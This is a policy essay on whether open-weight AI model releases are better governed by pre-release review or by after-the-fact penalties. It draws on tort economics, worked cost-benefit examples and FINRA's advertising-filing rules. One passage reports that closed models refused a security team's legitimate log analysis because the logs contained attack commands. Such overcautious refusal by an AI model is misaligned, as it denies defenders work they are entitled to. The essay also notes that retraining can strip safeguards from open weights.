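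Shavell found that compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't observe its precautions. A fully insured company whose premium doesn't depend on its precautions has no financial reason to take any. A utility with $200 million and a compulsory $1 billion policy might skip inspections that it would have paid for if its own money had been at risk. This objection is weaker for open weights than for a power plant, which needs careful operation for decades. A developer takes nearly all its precautions before the upload, when an insurer can examine the training data and test the model.

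Insurers would find the risk hard to price. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by published models. An insurer that thought the risk was 0.1% would charge a tenth as much as one that thought it was 1%. An insurer can also go bankrupt, so compulsory insurance raises the limit on what victims can collect but doesn't remove it.

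Compulsory insurance may also exclude developers that do little harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that both compulsory insurance and minimum-asset rules can keep people with few assets out of activities they should be able to pursue. A minimum-asset rule is the cruder of the two. Shavell (1986) imagined a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people willing to pay for the expected harm. A similar rule for open weights would exclude many universities and small companies, whereas a risk-based insurance premium would cost them little if their models were harmless.

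An insurance requirement also resembles pre-clearance. If a developer can't lawfully publish without a policy, an insurer can block the release by refusing to sell one, which makes the insurer a private reviewer with its own money at stake. If the developer publishes without a policy anyway, the authority can still only penalize it afterward.

### Punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that ordinary damages don't reach, because no one could compensate the victims. To make developers pay for the risk of such catastrophes, Weil would have courts add punitive damages, meaning damages above the victim's loss, in smaller cases where the developer can still pay.

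Suppose a release has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident with $50 million in damages, and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, but nobody could collect the $1 trillion afterward. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay $100 million more on average, and so would take the catastrophe into account when deciding whether to publish.

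Even the $1 billion may be more than the developer has. Perhaps for this reason, Weil's proposals now include compulsory insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk Weil gave in February 2026, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a combination of strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. American law would have to change first, because it currently requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, according to Weil's summary of the argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

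The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. Weil concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They would then avoid punitive damages, and everyone else would lose the warnings that small accidents provide. Weil would therefore award punitive damages mainly where the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would have to work out how closely the two risks were connected, which seems very difficult for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

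Open weights add two obstacles to holding the developer liable, and each lowers p. A victim would have to show which model the attacker used, but the developer has no records of what happens on private machines, and the attacker may have altered the weights. The developer would also argue that the attacker, who chose to commit the crime, was the real cause.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. One advantage of liability is that a developer that publishes a harmless model pays nothing and needs nobody's permission, and no official has to predict which models are harmless. But for open weights,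 liability depends on victims winning cases that would be unusually hard to prove, and on someone having enough money to pay them.

### Personal liability

Legislators could also punish the executives who approve a release. Shavell observed that the threat of prison can influence people who would take too little care if only their assets were at stake. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to the company or an insurer, and an executive of a nearly bankrupt company fears prison as much as anyone else. The penalty also has to outweigh only the executive's own gain from the release, which may be just a few million dollars even if the company stands to gain $400 million.

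Prison has drawbacks as a deterrent. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which lowers p, the probability of punishment, and they may be unable to arrest an executive who lives abroad. Imprisonment also costs the public money, while a fine brings money in. If the rule were vague, careful executives might refuse to approve the release of harmless models, because they would bear the punishment and the company would get most of the benefit.

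A less drastic step, also on Shavell's list, is to extend liability to parent companies or others with money and some control over the developer. This would stop a rich company from avoiding liability by making a risky release through a subsidiary with almost no assets. It would not help with a developer that has no rich parent.

### When a fine becomes a price

A fine that is too small to deter may also do harm. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, revisits *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a well-known field study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Some Israeli day-care centers began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents then came late. Gneezy and Rustichini argued that the fine had turned the extra care from an imposition on the staff into something parents could buy without feeling that they owed anything more.

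A fine might weaken an agreement among AI developers in the same way. Suppose a company has held back a model partly because it promised to. If the agreement then sets a fine of $1 million for publishing, the company's managers may start to see the fine as a fee. Rivals may see it that way too, and be less angry with a company that pays.

Parents at a day-care center are very different from corporate boards, though, and companies with legal departments probably already calculate the cost of breaking rules. The design of the fine also seems to matter. When a French city charged late parents in proportion to the delay and to their income, and could exclude their children as a last resort, lateness fell. Fines based on a developer's turnover, with expulsion for serious violations, would have a similar structure. Expulsion is also hard to mistake for a price, because a company expelled for its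 first serious violation can't pay to commit another.

### What a filing rule adds to a penalty

A rule that developers must file a model for review before publishing it still needs penalties. If a developer publishes without filing, the reviewer can only punish the developer afterward, so the deterrence condition applies as it would to any other violation.

A filing rule raises p considerably. Without one, to punish a dangerous release, an authority would have to prove that the model was dangerous, and perhaps that the developer knew it or that someone had come to harm. Under a filing rule, it needs to show only that the weights are public, that the model falls under the rule, and that the reviewer has no filing or had not yet cleared the release. Because the weights are on a public website and the reviewer has its own records, the authority could often prove the violation within days, which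 also shortens the delay. In the earlier example, the rule raises the chance of punishment from even to nearly certain, which is enough to deter the $200 million release.

The advantage is smaller if the developer files a misleading account of its tests, because the release then looks lawful and someone has to discover the deception before the developer can be penalized. The advantage disappears if nobody can tell who published the weights.

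A perfect filing rule would raise p to 1 but leave F and M unchanged, so the expected penalty can't exceed F + M. The statute limits F, the developer's assets limit how much of it anyone can collect, and M is whatever the developer would lose by expulsion. With F + M at $301 million, a developer that would gain $400 million by publishing will do so even knowing it will be punished. Governments can raise the maximum penalty with larger fines, compulsory insurance or a law that makes membership more valuable, and each increase will deter more developers. It may never be high enough to deter a company close to bankruptcy or someone who thinks that publishing is a duty.

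Above the ceiling, only stopping the upload works. Shavell noted that requiring precautions before an activity begins avoids the problem of firms that can't pay, although its success depends on the regulator's judgment. In urgent cases, the European Commission can already order a developer to keep a general-purpose model off the market before proceedings for a fine begin. But a developer willing to accept the penalty can ignore such an order unless someone else controls whether the weights go online.

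## When review beforehand does better than penalties afterwards

A reviewer can stop releases that no penalty would deter, but reviewers make mistakes, and review delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. Economists compared review and penalties as ways to control risk long before anyone published model weights, and most of their reasoning applies to weights too.

### Shavell's four considerations

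*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that bear on the choice between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The case for regulation is stronger if the party couldn't pay in full or would be likely to escape suit, and the case for liability is stronger if the party knows more than the authority.

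The developer usually knows more about its own model. It chose the training data, watched the model improve over months, and can run tests that no outsider would think of. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, reports that economic analyses tend to find developers best placed to avoid harm cheaply. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a regulator that can't tell which firms are riskier, so it sets one standard for all of them. Firms that pose little risk then spend too much on safety, and the most dangerous firms spend too little. Under liability, each firm uses what it knows about its own risk to decide how careful to be.

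The developer's advantage is smaller than this suggests. A reviewer who examines each model separately can adapt the standard to it, and can learn much of what the developer knows from its filing, although the developer may still choose flattering tests. The danger of a release also depends on who would misuse the model, and a government may know more about that than any company. An intelligence agency, for example, may know which groups have tried to obtain a pathogen. An extension of Shavell's model covers this situation, where the authority knows something about the risk that applies to every firm but that the firms don't know. If the firms underestimate the risk, liability alone leaves them too careless, and regulation can correct the error.

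A developer may also know the risk without having a reason to act on it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a developer's preferences are a poor guide to what is best for everyone. The developer may publish too readily if a popular free model hurts its competitors and other people suffer the harm from misuse. It may also withhold too much, because a closed model earns subscription revenue. Pre-clearance can correct only the first error, since a reviewer can block a release but can't compel one.

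The next two considerations favor review. The first is that many developers could not pay for a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental cases that companies unable to pay for the harm they might cause behave differently. The second is that injurers often escape lawsuits when harm is hard to trace or spread over many people, as Shavell observed. Harm from published weights is often hard to trace and can be widely spread. If a fraud takes $200 from each of 100,000 people, none of them has much reason to sue.

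The administrative cost of review depends on how many models the rule covers. Reviewers have to spend time on every filing, while courts deal only with releases that are alleged to have caused harm. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that by August 2025 developers had shared about 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama. No office could examine all of those. But very few companies can train a model near the frontier, so reviewing only their most capable models would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

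In Shavell's model, regulation does better than liability if firms are likely enough to avoid being sued, have few enough assets, or are similar enough to one another, and liability does better otherwise. For model weights, this suggests leaving ordinary models to liability, since the harm they do is mostly small enough for a developer to pay for, and reviewing before release the few that might contribute to a catastrophe.

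### Using review and liability together

A government can also use both. Shavell found that when liability works imperfectly but reasonably well, it is best to combine it with a minimum standard. The standard can then be lower than it would be on its own, because the threat of paying damages leads riskier firms to exceed it. If liability is weak enough, however, it adds nothing to the standard's effect.

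*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone goes bankrupt or escapes suit. It examines the negligence rule, under which a firm has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care a court will demand.

A developer that is fairly sure a court will expect about three months of testing will test more than it should, because a fourth month adds little work and guards against narrowly missing the standard. If the court might expect anything from a week to two years, the developer will test too little, because an extra month hardly changes its chance of meeting the standard. A minimum standard fixes the undertesting by ruling out the lowest levels of care, but it makes the overtesting worse.

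An earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), used genetic engineering as its example of high uncertainty and car accidents as its example of low uncertainty. Publishing the weights of a new frontier model is much closer to genetic engineering, because courts have had almost no chance to decide what a careful developer does. The 1987 version also suggested that regulation might have to be used alone where a harm is so new that nobody understands it but people suspect it could be catastrophic. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the paper's proof by adding a mild assumption.

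Under this approach, a developer that passes review would still be liable if it was careless. Kolstad and colleagues noted that courts did not accept compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defense. Keeping liability lets the reviewer focus on the worst dangers and leave fraud or harassment to the courts.

### The value of waiting

Shavell's list leaves out irreversibility, which Arrow and Fisher (1974) addressed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the idea with a forest that a government might clear for farmland. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits, it can study the forest and still clear it later.

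Arrow and Fisher compared three choices for a forest, which were to clear it now, preserve it forever, or wait, learn and then decide. An ordinary calculation leaves out the third choice and would clear the forest if the crops were worth more on average. Clearing now also has to be better than waiting, so it faces a stricter test. The extra value of waiting is the option value (economists often write "quasi-option value", because "option value" has another meaning in their field). It doesn't depend on disliking risk, because even someone who cares only about averages should be willing to give something up for the chance to learn before doing something irreversible.

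Publishing weights, like clearing a forest, can't be undone. Waiting to publish them is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. The OECD says that delay gains nothing when the ignorance can't be resolved. A review is one way to make sure the delay produces information.

Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument depends on information arriving whether or not the development goes ahead. That is more realistic for a forest than for an AI model. People learn far more about a model after its release than while it sits unused on a company's servers, because thousands of outsiders then retrain it and find uses that its developer never tried.

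Offering limited access first partly solves this problem if it lasts long enough. Commey notes that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it, having released smaller versions first. Kimi K3's eleven days as a hosted service were long enough to run some tests but probably too short to see how criminals would use the model. Even a long period of closed access won't reveal everything, because outsiders can't freely retrain the weights.

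Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where postponing a decision avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more warming. If a hospital suffers an attack that a better model would have helped it stop, publishing the model a year later doesn't undo the attack.

Option value is also easy to exaggerate. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some additional conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, an error in estimating how much harm a model could do may matter more than anything regulators would learn by waiting a few months to release its weights.

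### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model's weights would bring the world $2 billion more in benefits than keeping the model closed. There is a probability q that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also causes $50 billion in harm. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of model it is. Without a review, the expected value of the release in billions of dollars is

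2 − 50q

A review would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones. It would also delay every release, at a cost of $50 million each. A harmless model that passes brings $2 billion, and a dangerous model that slips through has a net cost of $48 billion. A blocked model brings nothing. With a review, the expected value is therefore

0.95 × (1 − q) × 2 − 0.2 × q × 48 − 0.05 = 1.85 − 11.5q

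The review is worthwhile if 1.85 − 11.5q is greater than 2 − 50q, which is true when q is above about 0.0039, or 0.4%. A review that costs $50 million and blocks one harmless model in twenty would therefore be worthwhile even if only one model in 250 were dangerous.

If the developer could withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm, or $5 billion, had happened, the expected value would be 2 − 5q without a review and 1.85 − 2.5q with one. The review would then be worthwhile only if 2.5q were greater than 0.15, which means q above 6%. That threshold is about fifteen times as high as the one for a model that nobody can withdraw. This assumes that a model withdrawn early still provides the full $2 billion in benefits. If it provided only a tenth of them, the threshold would be about 3.8%, still almost ten times as high.

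The example also illustrates option value. If q is 1%, publishing immediately is worth $1.5 billion on average. A perfect, instant test would raise that to $1.98 billion, so information is worth up to $480 million. The imperfect review adds $235 million, after accounting for its mistakes and delay.

A developer that could pay for only a small part of the harm would have little financial reason to run such a test voluntarily, however large the penalty.

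Penalties that work weaken the case for review. If the threat of a fine persuaded developers to withhold half of the dangerous models, the reviewer would find about half as many among the models still submitted. The original share of dangerous models would then have to be nearly 0.8% for review to be worthwhile. So q should be the chance that a model is dangerous given that its developer still wants to publish it.

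### Weaker tests and longer delays

Nobody knows whether a real review would catch 80% of dangerous models. The general formula makes it possible to try other figures. If a review catches a share c of dangerous models, wrongly blocks a share w of harmless ones and costs D in delay, and if publication brings B in benefits and L in harm, the review is worthwhile when

q > (wB + D) / (c(L − B) + wB)

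The numerator is the cost of reviewing a harmless model. Most of the denominator is the harm that the review prevents when a model is dangerous. The table applies the formula to four tests, keeping the other figures the same.

| Dangerous models caught | Harmless models blocked | Threshold if nobody can withdraw the model | Threshold if withdrawal limits the harm to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
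| 80% | 5% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 40% | 5% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 80% | 30% | 1.7% | 22% |
| 40% | 30% | 3.3% | 36% |

Halving the share of dangerous models that the review catches roughly doubles the threshold. Blocking 30% of harmless models instead of 5% raises it even more, because nearly all models are harmless. To be worth having, a reviewer should therefore worry at least as much about blocking harmless models as about missing dangerous ones.

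A test that blocked harmless and dangerous models equally often would be useless. It could beat publishing everything only when q was above 4%, and at that point publishing loses money on average, so it would be better to keep every model closed. Even with the good test in the first row, once q exceeds about 16%, so many dangerous models slip through that withholding every model is better than reviewing them.

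Delay may cost far more than $50 million, which is about what three months' delay would cost if it only postponed the $2 billion in benefits, discounted at 10% a year. But models go out of date quickly. Suppose that a better one will replace this model a year from now, however long the review takes, and that the benefits would come evenly until then. A three-month review would eliminate a quarter of those benefits, or $500 million, and raise the threshold from 0.4% to 1.6%, so a slow review can do as much damage as an inaccurate one.

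### Harmless models held back

Opponents of review can point to the same arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 models come up for review and four are dangerous. The reviewer will catch about three of the four and block about 50 harmless models. On the invented figures, review is barely worth doing, because the blocked models and delays cost $150 billion and the harm prevented is worth slightly more. But developers would see the reviewer block about sixteen harmless models for every dangerous one.

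If model weights are withheld, the people who lose out would often be those with the fewest alternatives. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in poorer regions risk being excluded if they can't build on models developed by others. It adds that for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing may outweigh the risks, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

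Some of the people who lose out would be defending against the same attacks that the reviewer wants to prevent. Commey describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, leaving the company's staff with more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. They first tried leading closed models, but safeguards blocked their requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. This is a clear case in which safeguards hindered a defender and open weights did not, but it is a single incident, and nobody measured how much GLM 5.2 helped.

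Commey uses a mathematical model to examine whom withholding an AI model would delay. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, train its own model or use a foreign one, but a small hospital probably can't. On Commey's illustrative figures, a sophisticated attacker needs 1.05 years on average to find a good enough substitute, and a typical defender needs 1.43. After a year, about 61% of attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. If the AI model were equally useful to both groups, publishing it then would add more to defenders' capabilities than to attackers'.

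Amateur attackers, by contrast, have few other ways to get a capable model, so they would otherwise lack nearly all the help that a published one gives them. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model closed was best in 38.2% of the quarter of cases with the most amateur misuse, but in only 2.5% of the quarter with the least. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they suggest that a reviewer should ask who would gain from a release as well as how capable the model is.

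One reply to the complaint about lost benefits is that blocking a harmless model seldom destroys its whole value, because the developer can still sell access, run more tests and apply again. If a wrongly blocked model lost only a quarter of its $2 billion value, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.4% to about 0.2%.

Second, review before release lets defenders have the model before the public does. Commey calculates the chance that they will put it to use before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers need 1.05 years, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it works only 11% of the time. An early-access program therefore needs to measure how quickly defenders fix things, because a long head start helps little if they are slow. Such a program also leaves out defenders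 whom nobody thought to invite.

### Tests that predict misuse poorly

A reviewer can block dangerous models without also blocking safe ones only if its tests can distinguish between them. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed set of tests for dangerous abilities, acknowledges that having these abilities is different from causing harm, which also depends on the user's intent, where the model runs and whether anything filters its answers. For example, a model might explain a laboratory technique perfectly, but a user without a laboratory could not carry it out.

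High scores have already proved hard to interpret. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge of hazardous biology. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A reviewer could have read these results as a warning that gpt-oss-120b was nearly as good as an expert, or as reassurance that it added little to what people could already download.

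Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically make comparisons with existing tools, although these comparisons are supposed to settle such questions. They also warn that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, because users may retrain the model and remove its protections.

Despite this last point, review of open weights can still be useful, because the reviewer can test the model after malicious retraining, as the Singapore Consensus recommends. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to people who call the review pointless because the reviewer tests a safe version and the attacker uses a different one. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them, and nobody takes that as a reason to leave safeguards out.

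Penalties also require good tests, because a developer deciding whether to risk a penalty has to predict what its model will be used for, and it has the same tests as the reviewer. The advantage of penalties is that a bad test does less damage. If a harmless model fails, the developer can disregard the result and publish the model without being penalized.

The table's first row for a weak test shows that catching just 40% of dangerous models would justify a review if more than 0.8% of models were dangerous. But confirming the 40% figure would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. Until there is one, neither a reviewer nor its critics can show how accurate the review is.

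### Keeping open models behind closed ones

Some opponents worry more about a permanent gap between open and closed models than about single mistakes. AI Frontiers argues that companies are settling into keeping their best models closed and publishing weights only for models behind the frontier. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, and Meta delayed its largest open model. If regulators adopted the same caution, everyone who needed the best AI would have to rent it from a few companies, which AI Frontiers compares to feudalism.

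Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing such a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Microsoft's industry letter adds the security argument that a few closed models would be single points of failure. The danger is more immediate for political activists. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* describes open models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian governments. Dissidents can hardly rely on a model that a company might switch off under government pressure.

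Review would probably widen the gap somewhat. Approval is easier to get for a closed model because its developer can promise to monitor users, which a publisher of open weights can't do. Large companies can also afford long reviews more easily than small ones.

But the gap exists without any review, and it has been shrinking. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. Commey reports the institute's earlier estimate of six to ten months. Even a short gap has some value, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has a similar tool.

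Review could make a short gap between open and closed models permanent, depending on what the reviewer does when it is unsure. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the closed frontier, and a standard set of tests for those that match it. If a model that matches the frontier can pass by showing that it isn't dangerous, the gap will close whenever open developers catch up. But open models will always stay behind if nobody can ever rule out danger at the frontier and the reviewer blocks every uncertain case.

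AI Frontiers would accept a rule that requires frontier developers, before release, to get an outside evaluation, share the results with a government institute and record their reasons for publishing. The rule would give the public most of the information that a review produces, while the developer would still decide whether to publish.

### How much evidence a block should need

AI Frontiers argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk, because nobody would accept limits on electricity or the web over unproven dangers. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source software project Drupal, takes a similar position in *Responsibility follows control*. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make a catastrophe much easier than existing tools do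 and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. For everything else, Buytaert would regulate whoever controls the relevant choice, such as the company that decides whether an AI system may delete a database without asking.

Buytaert accepts that publication is effectively irreversible and calls this the best argument for restricting it. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed the line into catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass deaths or something comparable, but expected one to do so eventually. Two months later, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. However, Anthropic sells competing models, and the risk it reported may not be catastrophic in Buytaert's sense.

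The worked example suggests that "clear evidence" is too strict a standard for irreversible harm. Publishing a model brings $2 billion but would cost $50 billion if the model were dangerous, so it loses money on average once the chance of danger passes 4%. If 0.4% of models are dangerous, a model that fails the test has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. Blocking it would be the right decision, even though it is 94% likely to be harmless. If the developer could withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm, the reviewer should block it only if the chance of danger were above 40%, so demanding strong evidence makes much more sense when a model can be withdrawn.

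Defenders of a high standard reasonably reply that the $50 billion is made up, and that anyone who wants to block a model can imagine a loss large enough to justify blocking it. At $5 trillion, a one-in-2,000 chance of danger would be enough, and no developer could prove that the chance was lower. Requiring strong evidence protects developers from this reasoning. A compromise would require good evidence of what the model can do, which tests can provide, but not proof that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe. The reviewer would then have to show, for example, that the model helped people with no training complete steps in making a pathogen that they couldn't complete with existing tools.

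Buytaert's other condition, that blocking the release must reduce the danger, is harder to get around. Suppose another developer will soon publish an equally capable model, so nine-tenths of the harm will happen anyway. Blocking the first model then prevents only $5 billion of harm, and the threshold for review rises from 0.4% to 6%, the same as if the developer could have withdrawn the model.

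## How FINRA's filing rules combine review and penalties

FINRA reviews most of its members' filed advertisements only after the public has seen them, but it can require a firm that misbehaves to file earlier. It also treats some material more strictly, for reasons that only partly apply to model weights.

### Approval inside the firm

FINRA's main rule is *2210. Communications with the Public*, and its strictest parts apply to retail communications. It defines these as written or electronic material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, so a website, a brochure or a television commercial can qualify. The material must be fair and balanced, must not mislead, and with a few exceptions must not predict how an investment will perform.

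Before a firm uses or files a retail communication, it needs approval from a registered principal, a manager at the firm who has qualified with FINRA to supervise that type of business. The firm records the principal's name and the date of approval and includes both in any filing, so FINRA knows who approved a misleading advertisement. The firm doesn't need this approval for posts in interactive online forums or for material that doesn't recommend or promote anything, but it still has to supervise both.

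Internal approval costs FINRA little because an employee of the firm does the work. Its weakness is that the employee works for the company that wants to run the advertisement, so FINRA wants its own staff to read some material too.

### Filing before use and after use

For one year after its membership takes effect, a new member must file its widely distributed advertisements at least 10 business days before first using them.

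Established firms have to file only a few kinds of advertisement with FINRA before using them. One kind ranks a fund against its competitors in a category that the fund company invented or that isn't generally published. Without this review, a company could keep inventing categories until its fund came first. Another kind promotes security futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a stock at a set price on a later date. The firm must file these advertisements at least 10 business days before first using them, and can't use them until it has made any changes FINRA specifies.

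Firms usually file an advertisement after they have started using it. If it promotes a particular mutual fund, or one of several types of complex investment, the firm has until 10 business days after first use to file it, and customers may buy the fund before then.

Firms can use much of their material without ever filing it. They can reuse an advertisement they have already filed, or update the figures in a template, without filing again. FINRA explains in its answers to common questions that changing the color scheme or replacing a fund's old name with its new one isn't a material change. FINRA can still ask to see unfiled material in a spot check. According to FINRA's *Advertising Regulation*, staff usually choose a group of firms and a topic of concern for these checks, such as a new type of product.

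### Filing without approval

Staff answer every filing with a letter. FINRA's *New and Pending Member Firms* lists three possible results: the advertisement appears to meet the standards, it needs revision, or the firm should not use it. The review costs $300 for the first ten pages. A firm can request an expedited review, which costs $600 and usually takes no more than three business days.

A new firm has to file an advertisement 10 business days before using it, but Rule 2210 doesn't require the firm to wait for FINRA's review letter. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports that staff took an average of 40 business days to review advance filings in 2023 and 17 in 2025. A new firm could therefore often start using an advertisement before FINRA finished reviewing it, but at its own risk, because a misleading advertisement breaks the rules whether or not the firm filed it. A firm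 using a fund ranking it created has less freedom, since it can't know what changes FINRA wants until it gets the letter.

A favorable letter doesn't make FINRA responsible for the advertisement. The firm may describe the advertisement as "Reviewed by FINRA" but must not suggest that FINRA endorses the product.

### Advance filing as a penalty

Rule 2210(c)(1)(B) lets FINRA staff order a firm that has departed from the rule's standards to file all its communications, or only those about certain products, at least 10 business days before using them. Firms don't normally file material for institutional investors, such as banks and pension funds, but the order can cover that too.

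Under FINRA's *9551. Failure to Comply with Public Communication Standards*, staff send the firm a written notice stating the specific grounds for the order and the facts behind them. The order takes effect 21 days later unless the firm asks for a hearing before then, which suspends the order. The hearing officer can approve the order, change it, withdraw it or impose another sanction. A firm under an order can later ask FINRA to relax or end it for good cause.

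The penalty is a mild form of pre-clearance, because the firm has to wait a set period but doesn't need FINRA's approval. Unlike a fine, the order works on rich and poor firms alike, because it delays every advertisement it covers. It also helps a small review staff decide where to look, without delaying firms that have done nothing wrong.

But if the firm ignores the order, FINRA has to rely on fines, suspension or expulsion. FINRA's annual statistics don't count these orders separately, so it is hard to tell how often staff issue them or whether firms behave better afterward.

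### Options and public offerings

FINRA requires advance approval for some advertisements about options, which are contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Before a customer trades standardized options, the firm has to provide an official document explaining the risks. Under FINRA's *2220. Options Communications*, a firm advertising to retail customers who haven't yet received that document must submit the advertisement at least 10 calendar days before using it. The firm must also "wait for FINRA staff approval", according to the filing chart in FINRA's *What and When to File with Advertising Regulation*. If FINRA disapproves the advertisement, the firm has to resubmit it and get approval before using it. These advertisements generally can't recommend anything, give performance figures or name particular securities.

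Rule 2220 also allows FINRA to require firms that break its standards to file in advance, but for no more than a year. Rule 2210 sets no maximum, although the notice must state how long the order will last.

Public offerings have to wait as well. When a company sells shares to the public, it usually pays broker-dealers called underwriters to manage the sale. FINRA's *5110. Corporate Financing Rule* bars members from selling securities in a covered offering until they have filed the documents and FINRA has given an opinion that it has no objection to the underwriting terms. Members can't go ahead just because FINRA hasn't responded, however long it takes.

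FINRA reviews only the underwriting terms and doesn't approve or disapprove the offering itself, according to a 2019 notice reproduced by Justia (2019). It could therefore have no objection to the sale of shares in a company likely to fail, as long as the underwriters' terms were fair.

Rule 5110 exempts most investment-grade debt from this review, along with many offerings by "experienced issuers", companies that have reported to the SEC for at least three years and have enough stock held by outside investors, usually at least $150 million worth. In a private placement, where a company sells securities without a public offering, members generally file within 15 calendar days after the first sale, according to Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 5123*.

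| What the firm files | When it files | Must it wait for FINRA's answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new firm's public advertisements | 10 business days before use | No, only for the 10 days |
| Advertisements from a firm under a (c)(1)(B) order | 10 business days before use | No, only for the 10 days |
| Homemade fund rankings and security futures | 10 business days before use | Yes, and make any changes |
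| Options advertisements used before the risk document | 10 calendar days before use | Yes, for approval |
| Public offerings | Within 3 business days of filing with the SEC | Yes, for a no-objection opinion |
| Other advertisements for particular funds | Within 10 business days after use | No |
| Private placements | Within 15 calendar days after the first sale | No |

### How much FINRA reviews and punishes

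In 2024 FINRA reviewed 75,125 advertisements and other sales communications and 1,209 public offerings, according to its *Key Statistics*. It ordered $75.6 million in fines and disgorgement (the surrender of improper profits) and $24 million in restitution to customers. These amounts cover violations of all kinds, not just misleading advertisements. Fines and disgorgement for the whole industry that year totaled much less than the $200 million that a single release was worth in the earlier example.

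FINRA expelled four firms that year, about one in 800 of the 3,249 that ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports. It punished far more individuals, barring 182 from the industry and suspending 354. Since June 2025, a firm that has used up its appeals within FINRA can usually stay in business until the SEC has reviewed its expulsion, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process*.

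Fines in 2025 came to $74.2 million, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. This total excludes disgorgement, so it isn't comparable with the 2024 figure. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* attributes $26 million of the fines to a single case against Robinhood Securities. Without that case, the total would have been 15% lower than in 2024. Communications violations ranked second by total fines, behind money-laundering failures, according to PLANADVISER.

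FINRA reports that from 2023 to 2025 its staff reviewed 4,501 retail communications that firms had to file before use and 172,898 that they had to file afterward, so only about one in 40 was filed before use. Staff found fault with 24% of those filed before use and 10% of those filed afterward, counting technical errors as well as serious ones.

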